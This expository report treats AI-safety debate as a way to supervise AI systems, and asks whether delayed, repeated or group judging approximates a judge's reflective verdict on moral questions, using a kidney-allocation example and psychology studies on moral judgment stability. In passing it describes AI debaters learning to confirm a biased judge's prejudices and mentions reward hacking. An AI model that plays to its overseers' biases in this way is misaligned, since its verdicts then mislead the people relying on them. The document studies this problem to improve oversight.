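# Delayed, repeated and group judging as stand-ins for a judge's reflective verdict

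## The verdict a judge would reach on reflection, and why stand-ins are used

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A person who could not find or even check the right answer alone may still be able to tell which of two well-matched debaters has the better case, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

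Most experiments on debate use questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Moral questions don't come with known answers, so people who design debates about them often aim for the judge's reflective verdict, which is the verdict the judge would give after adequate time, information and thought. Nobody can observe the reflective verdict, so designers use stand-ins, such as the verdict the same judge gives a week later, after another round of argument, or after talking the question over with other judges. It isn't obvious that any of these is closer to the reflective verdict than the judge's first answer was.

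This report uses one invented case as its example throughout. A hospital has one kidney and two patients who match it. The first is 35 and has waited one year, and her doctors expect a transplant to give her about twenty-five more years of life. The second is 60, has waited six years, and would gain about ten years. One AI debater argues for the younger patient and the other argues for the patient who has waited longer. The judge reads both arguments and chooses.

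### How the verdict becomes the reward

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's win is the other's loss), and each debater is trained to increase its chance of winning. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assign the sides, as the kidney case does.

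The judge's verdict is the only reward in the debate game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes that role explicit and evaluates debate mainly as a way of labelling rewards for training. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested that developers train a reward predictor, a model that imitates human verdicts, and let it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give the answer it would have opened with.

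If judges favour younger patients for reasons they would reject on reflection, the reward predictor learns that bias, the debaters learn to appeal to it, and the finished system gives answers shaped by it to people who never see a debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists moral blind spots, limited attention and reasoning flaws among the ways human judges could introduce systematic error into a training signal.

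Debate can correct or reinforce such errors, depending on the judge. The 2018 proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but the proposal describes this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and not in others. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier that improves the verdicts of a biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias, but worsens those of a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because the debaters learn to confirm it. They suspected that a threshold of judging ability separates the two outcomes, but said that this was only intuition and that they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

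The mathematics behind debate makes a further assumption about the judge that is important for moral questions. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a function H, which takes a statement and returns true or false in polynomial time (time that grows moderately with the length of the question). If H answers a question q unaided, it can solve the class of problems called P. If an AI system proposes an answer x and H only has to check it, the two together can solve the larger class NP, written ∃x.H(q, x), which means that H accepts some x. Adding an opponent who searches for an objection y that would defeat x changes the formula to ∃x∀y.H(q, x, y), which means that some answer survives every objection. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

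This is meant only as an analogy, but H is a function, so it always returns the same output for the same input. A judge who reads the kidney debate on Monday and chooses the younger patient, then reads the identical transcript on Thursday and chooses the other, doesn't fit this definition of H. For such a judge, perfect play leads to no fixed answer unless one of the two verdicts better reflects what the judge really thinks.

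### Why moral questions have no answer key

Measuring debate is straightforward with an answer key, which both of the following results required. In the only experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in full, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The gains are smaller with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), their accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.61% after it.

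Irving and Askell recognised a problem with testing debate. Developers want to use it for questions that have no other source of truth, since if they had one they could train on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell advised starting with verifiable subjects and working up to questions about values. Progress towards those questions has been slow. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment in training models through debate, still leaves "fuzzy" tasks, those without an automatic check, to future work.

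Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gathered 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions for four language models to debate before a fifth, weaker model as judge. They had no answer key and state that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, but they could compute who won. When the debaters spoke in sequence, so that the second could answer the first within each round, the judge favoured the second. This is a fault even without an answer key, because the right answer to a moral dilemma cannot depend on which debater spoke last. The team also tested the four debating models beforehand by asking each for its own view and then rewording the questions. They discarded every question on which any model changed its stance, which left only 145 of the 300.

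Checks of this sort serve as a partial answer key. Irving and Askell gave the example of hiring decisions based on résumés. An experimenter may not know whether an applicant deserves a call back, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American. Likewise, nobody can mark the kidney verdict right or wrong, but it is defective if it changes when the two patients swap places on the page. However, a judge could pass every such check and still decide, after a month's thought, that the verdict was a mistake.

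The 2018 debate proposal acknowledges that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a hidden photograph and still doubt it for complex moral questions. It asks whether argument would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. It suggests testing this on a subject where unaided answers are prone to bias, to see whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

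### The answer people would give without their limits

Calling a moral sentiment wrong "to begin with" requires some standard that it falls short of, and Irving and Askell supplied one. They listed reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases, and their quick answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment. They lack knowledge that the question calls for, and they have limited capacity to think a hard matter through, especially in a short time. Irving and Askell added that what counts as correct may also depend on the community the question concerns. Now suppose that someone points out a person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, and that the person has access to all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Alignment with human values could mean agreement with "the answer they give then, after these limitations have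 been removed".

They call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers more often use for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The reflective verdict, as defined above, is a related but more modest idea, since it requires adequate rather than infinite time, information and thought.

Irving and Askell doubted their own definition, writing that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept when applied to humans. Psychologists know that moral judgment draws on many brain areas and that reasoning plays a real but limited part in it, which does not match the picture of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell. Irving and Askell also expected people and cultures to go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection. For those cases they recommended caution. An AI system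 that detects the disagreement can choose something reasonable on either view, or do nothing while people deliberate further. Doing nothing does not work in the kidney case, because a donated kidney does not keep and neither patient would get it.

Two of the questions they put to social scientists were, in effect, requests for stand-ins. One was how to tell good judges from bad, and the possible filters they named included comparing a judge's verdicts with those of "people given more time to think", other judges or known experts. The other was whether teams judge better than individuals, either by majority vote or by discussing an answer together. They would like a filter that works without an independent source of truth, but they concede that experimenters need such a source to test it. They also note that a majority vote can strengthen weakly bad judgment as well as weakly good judgment.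 Neither proposal therefore gets around the lack of known correct answers.

### Rawls's considered judgments

The idea that some moral verdicts deserve more trust because of how people reached them is much older than AI debate. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He started from the "considered judgments" of "competent judges" and defined both terms with some care.

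For Rawls, a competent judge has normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, and knowledge of the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and making allowance for one's own leanings. Finally, the judge needs sympathetic knowledge, the ability to imagine each of the conflicting interests and weigh it as carefully as if it were one's own. Rawls insisted on leaving the judge's conclusions out of these requirements because he wanted to use judges' verdicts as evidence for moral principles, and choosing judges by their principles would have made the argument circular. A designer makes this mistake by recruiting people for a debate panel because their answers about kidneys sound sensible.

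Competent people can still sometimes judge badly, so Rawls set conditions on the judgment too. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome. The judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair chance for everyone concerned to state their side. The judge must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. If they decide differently from one day to the next, or split into thirds, none of those verdicts counts as considered. Rawls required stability because it seemed unreasonable to him to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it.

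Debate at its best meets the condition about hearing both sides. There is also some evidence for the condition about certainty, at least on factual questions: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that the verdicts judges held with high confidence after a debate were more reliable. Nearly every stand-in is meant to measure stability, but Rawls made stability one requirement among several, and a procedure that aims for it alone can go wrong. For example, a person may always favour the younger patient out of unexamined habit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained to argue moral dilemmas and grade its own arguments, and concludes that training can make such a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment.

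Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases. He preferred cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life, since people have had a chance to reflect on those. An invented choice between two kidney patients meets nearly none of these criteria. Rawls could accept the restriction because he meant to collect verdicts on easy cases, find principles that reproduce them, and apply those principles to the rest. Designers of moral debates want verdicts directly on the hard cases, where he thought untutored judgment was least reliable.

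### Different routes, different destinations

Even a judge with unlimited time and information might not arrive at a single verdict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. One of his worries is that the result depends on the order of reflection. Someone who reads the same books or has the same experiences in a different order may settle on different values. A judge who first considers the twenty-five years the younger patient stands to gain may come to see the waiting list as red tape, while one who first considers the six-year wait may come to see the list as a promise. Asking people afterwards whether they stand by the change doesn't help much, because someone whom a novel has converted to egoism will naturally describe the conversion as an insight. Carlsmith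 allows that many ways of reflecting might lead to the same values, or at least rule out some of the same options. Where they don't, he thinks a person has to choose which version of themselves to listen to, and further reflection won't settle that choice. For a designer, this means that there may be no single reflective verdict on the kidney, and that the choice of procedure for reflection partly determines the answer.

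### The stand-ins

A designer can use a stand-in to check the quick verdicts that judges give straight after a debate, or to replace them, so that the reward predictor learns from the later verdict instead. Either way, the designer assumes that the later verdict is better.

The simplest stand-in is to ask the same judge the identical kidney question on another occasion, with nothing new to read. The designer then counts reversals, meaning changes from one patient to the other. Some answers do reverse, and how often this happens provides a baseline for judging every other kind of change.

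In delayed judging, the judge waits days or weeks after the debate before giving a verdict. The hope is that the influence of good phrasing will fade while the judge still remembers the reasons, though the judge may forget the reasons too.

Unlike waiting, which gives the judge more time, extra rebuttal rounds give the judge more argument, as each debater answers what the other has said. Irving and colleagues proposed accompanying these rounds with a simple measurement, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether it settles. They wrote that if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, the model is not working.

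Deliberation brings in other people. Several judges may discuss the two patients before they vote. Alternatively, an organiser may run a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. A judge in such a group may hear from someone who has spent six years on dialysis, but may also go along with the group because everyone else has already decided.

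## What would show that a changed verdict comes from reflection

Suppose the judge in the kidney case chooses the younger patient straight after the debate and, a week later, the patient who has waited longer. She may have thought the matter over, but she may also have forgotten half the transcript, or found the choice so close that she could have gone either way on either day. A designer who wants to use the later verdict as a stand-in for her reflective verdict needs to decide in advance what evidence would show that reflection produced the change.

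A designer could reasonably apply five tests. Judges can pass any one of them without having reflected, so the designer has to choose which combination to require.

### Five tests

The most obvious test is whether the verdict stays the same under further thought, for example whether the judge still favours the patient who has waited six years after thinking about the case for another month. This is close to Rawls's condition that a considered judgment be stable. The test's weakness is that people's prejudices are often stable too.

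A reflective verdict should also stay the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the wording or order of the arguments. For instance, the judge should choose the same patient whichever debater speaks first. Passing this test doesn't tell a designer much, because a judge who picks younger patients out of habit will pick them whoever speaks first. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. Speaking order is obviously irrelevant, but the debaters are partly arguing about whether age is.

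Judges who are reflecting should respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. The kidney judge should move further when a debater shows that the estimate of twenty-five extra years comes from much healthier patients than when the debater merely repeats that young people deserve a chance. Experimenters can test for this with or without a delay, but somebody has to grade the arguments first, without an answer key, and graders who share the judge's bias will overrate the arguments that fit that bias.

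Another kind of evidence comes from separate judges, or separate groups, who read the same material and change their verdicts in the same direction. The shared direction may reflect a common response to reasons, but a slanted transcript or plain noise can also produce it. Suppose forty judges read the kidney debate without ever meeting, and twelve switch when they answer again, nine of them towards the patient who has waited longer. If thirty of the forty first favoured the younger patient, and every judge had a 30% chance of switching for no reason, then on average nine would switch towards the longer wait and three the other way.

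Finally, the designer can show the judge her two conflicting verdicts, such as her two choices of patient in the kidney case, and ask whether she stands by the new one. But she may say yes just to please whoever is asking. She may also sincerely endorse a change that was no improvement, as Carlsmith's convert to egoism does.

The tests work better together because they catch different faults. A judge who answers at random won't settle on a verdict. A judge who is swayed by whichever debater speaks last will give a different answer when the speaking order changes. A prejudiced judge is harder to detect because he can pass every test except the one about argument strength, which he fails by barely responding to any argument or by responding only to arguments for one side.

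### Why stability is not enough

Imagine a judge who thinks that anyone over 55 has already had a fair share of life, and who has never questioned this. He chooses the younger patient on Monday, on Thursday and a year later. If the designer scores judges by how seldom they reverse, this judge gets a perfect score. A second judge changes her verdict once, when she learns that a clerical error has already made the older patient miss two kidneys. She scores worse, even though she responded to a reason and he didn't.

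Stability measures only how well a judge's verdicts agree with one another. Any fixed rule, even "choose whoever comes first in the alphabet", produces perfect agreement, so high stability is compatible with any verdict and any way of reaching it. This matters more when the verdicts become training data. A developer who keeps only the judges with the fewest reversals will tend to keep people with fixed opinions, and the reward predictor will learn those opinions with less noise.

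Reversals are ambiguous too. A judge who has thought hard about the two patients may conclude that their claims are almost equal, so she might answer differently on different days. Stability is still worth measuring, because a designer can't learn much from a verdict that flips at random, but the designer also needs some evidence about why the judge holds the verdict.

### Showing people that their choices conflict

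Economists have studied whether people regard a choice as a mistake once they see that it breaks an axiom, a basic rule of rational choice. These studies used gambles rather than moral cases.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested the sure-thing principle, part of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same result whenever some event occurs, that event should not affect the choice between them. Many people break the principle in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and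 try for the $5 million in the second, even though the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern, though the sample was tiny and no money was at stake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, describes the possibility that people consider their own violations rational and keep them on purpose, in which case the axiom may be the wrong standard. Similarly, in a debate, a judge who still chooses the younger patient after reading the best case for the waiting list may have understood that case and rejected it, or she may not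 have followed it, and her verdict alone doesn't show which.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) changed the procedure so that the objection came from the participants themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, first read a series of rules and decided whether they wanted each one to make choices for them or would rather choose for themselves. Six rules were standard axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Another six reversed those axioms; reversed transitivity, for example, would require someone with those preferences to choose C over A. The reversed rules were a control, since people who agree with whatever an experimenter shows them would accept those too. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

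Nielsen and Rehbeck then gave the participants 33 choices between gambles, picked because earlier experiments had found violations with them. Real money depended on the answers. Accepting an axiom had no detectable effect on whether people followed it. They broke it 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not. Finally, each participant saw every axiom they had accepted and broken, next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave both as they were.

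Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people. It covered only the independence axiom, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another must keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

| Rules and setting | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
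|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Six reversed axioms, laboratory | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom usually kept the axiom and changed their choices. With the reversed axioms, they more often dropped the rule. The few people who accept a reversed axiom might be unusual, so Nielsen and Rehbeck looked separately at those who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite. These people changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the real axiom and 19% of conflicts with the reversed one. The difference is good evidence that they were responding to what the rules meant. But 19% is high for a rule that makes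 no sense, which suggests that some of the revision was simple obedience.

The results for independence are less encouraging, and they narrow the apparent gap between this experiment and Slovic and Tversky's. Even in the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence in only about a third of conflicts. Online, Nielsen and Rehbeck found no detectable difference between how people treated independence and its opposite, which they attributed to noisier answers from less attentive participants. If the kidney judges were also inattentive, a designer could confront them with their own principles and see a third of them revise without learning anything about reflection.

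Two further findings make it hard to treat revision as proof of reflection. Online participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer) were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did the two about equally often. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that quick answers can come from strong preferences and warn against reading much into these correlations. Still, if changing choices to fit a rule were a reliable sign of careful thought, one would expect more reflective people to do it more.

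Participants could also revise their choices only where there was a conflict, because Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that extra opportunities would tire them. So nobody knows how many choices people would have changed if they had seen them again without a conflict. To find out, a designer can also show some kidney judges one of their own verdicts that agrees with the principle they endorsed, and count how many change it anyway.

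Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that a revised choice better reflects what a person wants, because the person has strictly more information when revising. This is reasonable when the rule and the choices are on the screen together, but much less so for a judge who answers again after a week, because she may remember less of the debate than she did the first time.

### Asking people to think harder

Some stand-ins give judges more opportunity to think without confronting them with a conflict. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether encouraging people to reflect in this way changes their answers. Surveys had found that ordinary people often disagree with philosophers about famous thought experiments, and some philosophers had replied that people would answer differently if they reflected. The team ran five online experiments with just over 1,800 people in total.

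Some participants read a case and answered as usual. Others received one of four prompts to reflect:

- a forced wait of 40 to 60 seconds, with encouragement to read slowly and think about variations of the case
- a promise of double pay for the "right" answer
- a warning that they would have to explain their answer in detail
- a mathematical puzzle beforehand, to encourage analytical thinking

The cases came from the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of language. In one, Wanda reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Participants said whether she knows what time it is. Most philosophers say she doesn't.

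The prompts had almost no effect. Of 18 comparisons between a prompted group and an unprompted one, Kneer and colleagues count two that showed any influence. Both involved the clock case, and in both the prompted group agreed with philosophers less. The evidence for even these two is weak. In the first experiment, with 179 participants, the promise of money and the request for reasons had seemed to move people towards the philosophers' answer. When the team repeated those conditions with 264 new people, the difference went the other way, and only the money group differed clearly from the unprompted group (p = 0.004, against p = 0.15 for the group that expected to give reasons). Participants who took longer without being prompted answered much like those who were quick, and people who reported a taste for analytical thinking answered much like those who didn't.

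These experiments compared groups of different people, each of whom answered under one condition. If a prompt had moved ten people in one direction and ten in the other, the totals would have looked the same as if nobody had moved. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raised a related problem in *Moral Framing Effects Within Subjects* (2021). Earlier experiments on moral framing effects, which are changes in moral judgment caused by wording alone, had shown different wordings to different people, so they couldn't measure how far any one person's judgment depended on the wording. Their study therefore tested the same people under both wordings. A designer who wants to know whether a particular judge is reliable needs to do this too, by giving her the kidney case twice with the patients described differently.

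Kneer and colleagues also measured improvement as agreement with philosophers, which is a valid measure only if the philosophers are right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, avoided this problem by testing whether judgments depended on order and framing. They gave professional philosophers and a comparison group of academics from other fields versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Participants also judged a version of Tversky and Kahneman's scenario about a deadly disease. In the original, a programme with a certain outcome tends to seem more attractive when it is described as saving 200 of 600 people than when it is described as one under which 400 die.

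Order and framing substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, no less than those of the other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering, while the experimenters encouraged them to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". Considering these alternatives is almost exactly what a person would need to do to notice a framing effect, but the delay and encouragement didn't reduce the effects.

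In an earlier experiment, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw a set of moral cases also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This matters when confronting judges with their own principles. If the kidney judge states her principle after giving her verdict, the same accident, such as the order of the cases, may have influenced both, and agreement between them would then mean little. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants chose their rules before they saw the gambles, which is the better order.

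### Two readings of the null results

These results could mean that reflection changes people's answers very little. Kneer and colleagues lean towards this interpretation. They say that, counting earlier work, researchers have now tried eight ways of getting people to reflect, and that none has produced evidence that reflection changes people's answers or protects those answers from irrelevant influences. They can't rule out small effects, but argue that these wouldn't matter much. In one of their cases, a student who has learned a date blanks in an exam and then gives the correct year without conviction. More than 80% of the unprompted participants said that she knew the date, but only about 30% said that she believed it. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, and a small effect of reflection would leave most of the gap between those two percentages in place.

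*Does Reflection Reduce the Epistemic Side-Effect Effect?* (2026) reports experiments that used stronger measures on another of their cases, in which people are more willing to say that a film executive knew about a side effect when it was bad than when it was good. Participants saw the good and bad versions together and were given an explanation of the effect. The paper presents the results as a challenge to the view that the difference is just a mistake.

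Alternatively, the prompts may have produced very little reflection. A 40-second wait is only about twice as long as it takes to read the film case at a leisurely pace. Kneer and colleagues paid participants between 20 and 50 cents, so the promise of double pay was worth at most another 50 cents. In the experiment about the exam, they kept 385 people and excluded 233 who failed an attention check or a comprehension question. It's hard to believe that many people in this setting reconsidered their concept of knowledge. The objection has less force against Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, since philosophers think about such cases for a living, but a pause in a questionnaire still gives them far less time to reflect than a week would.

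People may also have reflected and correctly concluded that their first answers were right. This could explain some of the results about knowledge and language, but it can't explain the order effects. When two groups reach different verdicts because they saw the same cases in different orders, at least some people would have answered differently for no good reason.

Whether a changed verdict comes from reflection depends heavily on what counts as reflection. Kneer and colleagues tested what they call a thin conception, which consists of attention, focus and mental effort. They contrast this with thicker conceptions, such as the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's, which requires a dialogue that varies the examples, draws out their implications and offers other interpretations. They acknowledge that their experiments did not test whether that sort of reflection changes people's minds. A debate between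 two AI systems is closer to Kauppinen's dialogue than to a 40-second wait, because the debaters supply considerations that the judge might never have thought of. The null results are therefore a serious problem for a designer who plans to show judges the same kidney question again and tell them to think carefully, but they are much less relevant to extra rounds of argument or discussion with other people.

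A designer can partly separate the two main readings by adding a question on which more thought clearly helps, such as a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. If judges who must pause do better on the puzzle but give the same kidney verdicts as everyone else, the pause made them think, but thinking didn't change their moral judgment. If they do no better on the puzzle, the designer needs a stronger prompt before drawing any conclusion about reflection.

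## Judging the same question again: how much verdicts move on their own

To tell whether a delay, a rebuttal or a discussion changed judges' minds, a designer needs to know how often judges reverse their verdicts when they have read nothing new. Several teams have measured this baseline for moral questions, and two used choices between kidney patients.

### The same dilemmas a week later

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) had 241 people judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save others. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can flip a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Rehren changed the characters'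 names between rounds to make people less likely to recognise the stories.

The first two rounds had 288 valid participants, some of whom dropped out before the third. Among the 288, the correlation between first and second answers averaged .66, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. About 49% of ratings shifted by at least a point, and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged more than three and a half points, so most were not small shifts.

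*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, an earlier experiment with 122 adults, also produced a correlation of .66. But that figure compares each person's average over five dilemmas, and averages should be steadier than single answers, so the match is less reassuring than it looks.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried several explanations for the changes, but none worked well. One was that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas might be unusually unstable because the dilemmas are designed to make people waver. Rehren reanalysed another team's data on 127 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that includes general moral statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." After two and a half years, 13% to 20% of answers had reversed, depending on the type of statement. That is only slightly more than the share of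 dilemma verdicts that reversed in a week. The samples and questions differ, but if most reversals were real changes of mind, one would expect far more of them after two and a half years.

Only 45% of the smaller shifts were toward more extreme ratings, so greater confidence the second time doesn't explain them, and it can't explain reversals. The reversals were spread across many participants. About 46% of participants never reversed on any dilemma, and most of those who did reversed on only one or two.

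The explanation that matters most here, that people thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for a reason, probably accounts for only a minority of the reversals. Changes of that kind ought to last, but people who had reversed between the first and second rounds had about 7.6 times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Scores on a scale of open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse. When the researchers asked directly, about 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. The 19% is a rough figure because people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments, but it would have to be far too low for reasons to explain most of the reversals.

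### Choosing between kidney patients again and again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two fictional patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients or their features shuffled to hide the repetition.

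The analysis covered 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals were also about 99% consistent with themselves. On the four pairs that divided people, they went against their own usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the decision was for that person. Careless clicking doesn't explain the inconsistency. In the second experiment, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, people also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1).

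To measure closeness, the team estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose a judge in the kidney case gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.2 to each year of waiting. The younger patient would gain 15 more years of life but has waited 5 fewer years, so the younger patient's score is higher by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. This gives the younger patient a 62% chance of being chosen. If the judge answers twice, her verdicts will differ about 47% of the time (2 × .62 × .38), even though her weights stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have been indifferent between patients with similar scores, which a forced choice hides.

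In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more people. Each session again had 60 pairs, now with eight features per patient. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Those 404 were probably more diligent than the people who left, so an ordinary pool of paid judges might be less consistent.

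The team defined response stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. Instability is the remaining share, and its average ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was lowest on the two pairs where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher where the features were evenly split.

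The measure overstates the consistency of people who waver, because it takes whichever answer they gave more often as the standard. A person who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would score about 66% on average, rather than 50%. Guessing would therefore produce average instability of about 34%, so average instability of 20% is more than half the level expected from guessing.

Keswani and colleagues found that people's verdicts were less stable on pairs that were close for them, when they used more features, and when they took longer. They conclude that instability isn't just random noise. But a constant amount of noise would also change close decisions more often than easy ones, so the link with difficulty doesn't show that people were reconsidering their verdicts.

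### When the whole way of deciding seems to change

A judge could also give the same answers to six repeated pairs while changing how she decides in general. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random choices, and calculated model stability from how often the predictions agreed:

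model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is (.85 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .70. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (a correlation of −.12).

Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same unchanging person will disagree somewhat. To measure how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. In their second experiment, models of the same simulated participant agreed across sessions 89% of the time, compared with 80% for models of the same real person and 73% for models of two different people. The team was surprised that agreement was not much higher within a person than between people. Part of the explanation may be that the comparisons between people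 used models built from all of each person's sessions, while the comparisons within a person used models built from one session each, which were noisier.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few factors and came to rely on fewer |
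| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more factors, then came to rely on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many factors |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many factors and changed their weights |

The last group also answered faster than the third, which may mean that they deliberated less. The evidence that their weights kept changing is a strong correlation (.74) between session number and total change in weights. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because that total can only go up as sessions accumulate.

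The first two groups are the difficult ones to interpret. A person who starts by weighing eight features and ends by looking mainly at years of life gained may be tired or bored and have found a way to finish sooner, or she may have worked out through practice what she cares about. Her choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues note that people often construct their preferences while choosing, and that they may start with a complicated approach and simplify it. A designer should prefer her early verdicts if she was tired, but her later verdicts are closer to the reflective one if she had settled on a view.

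Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and their actual choices was largest in the two groups with stable answers, because they named more features than they used. They may still have cared about the features they had stopped considering, or they may have overstated how thorough they had been. The statistical evidence for the gap was borderline, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead. A designer could ask more directly by showing the judge that waiting time no longer affects her verdicts and asking whether it should.

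Instability also affects models trained on the verdicts. One type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Some of that error is unavoidable, because no model can predict choices that vary at random.

### No opinion, or a bad measure?

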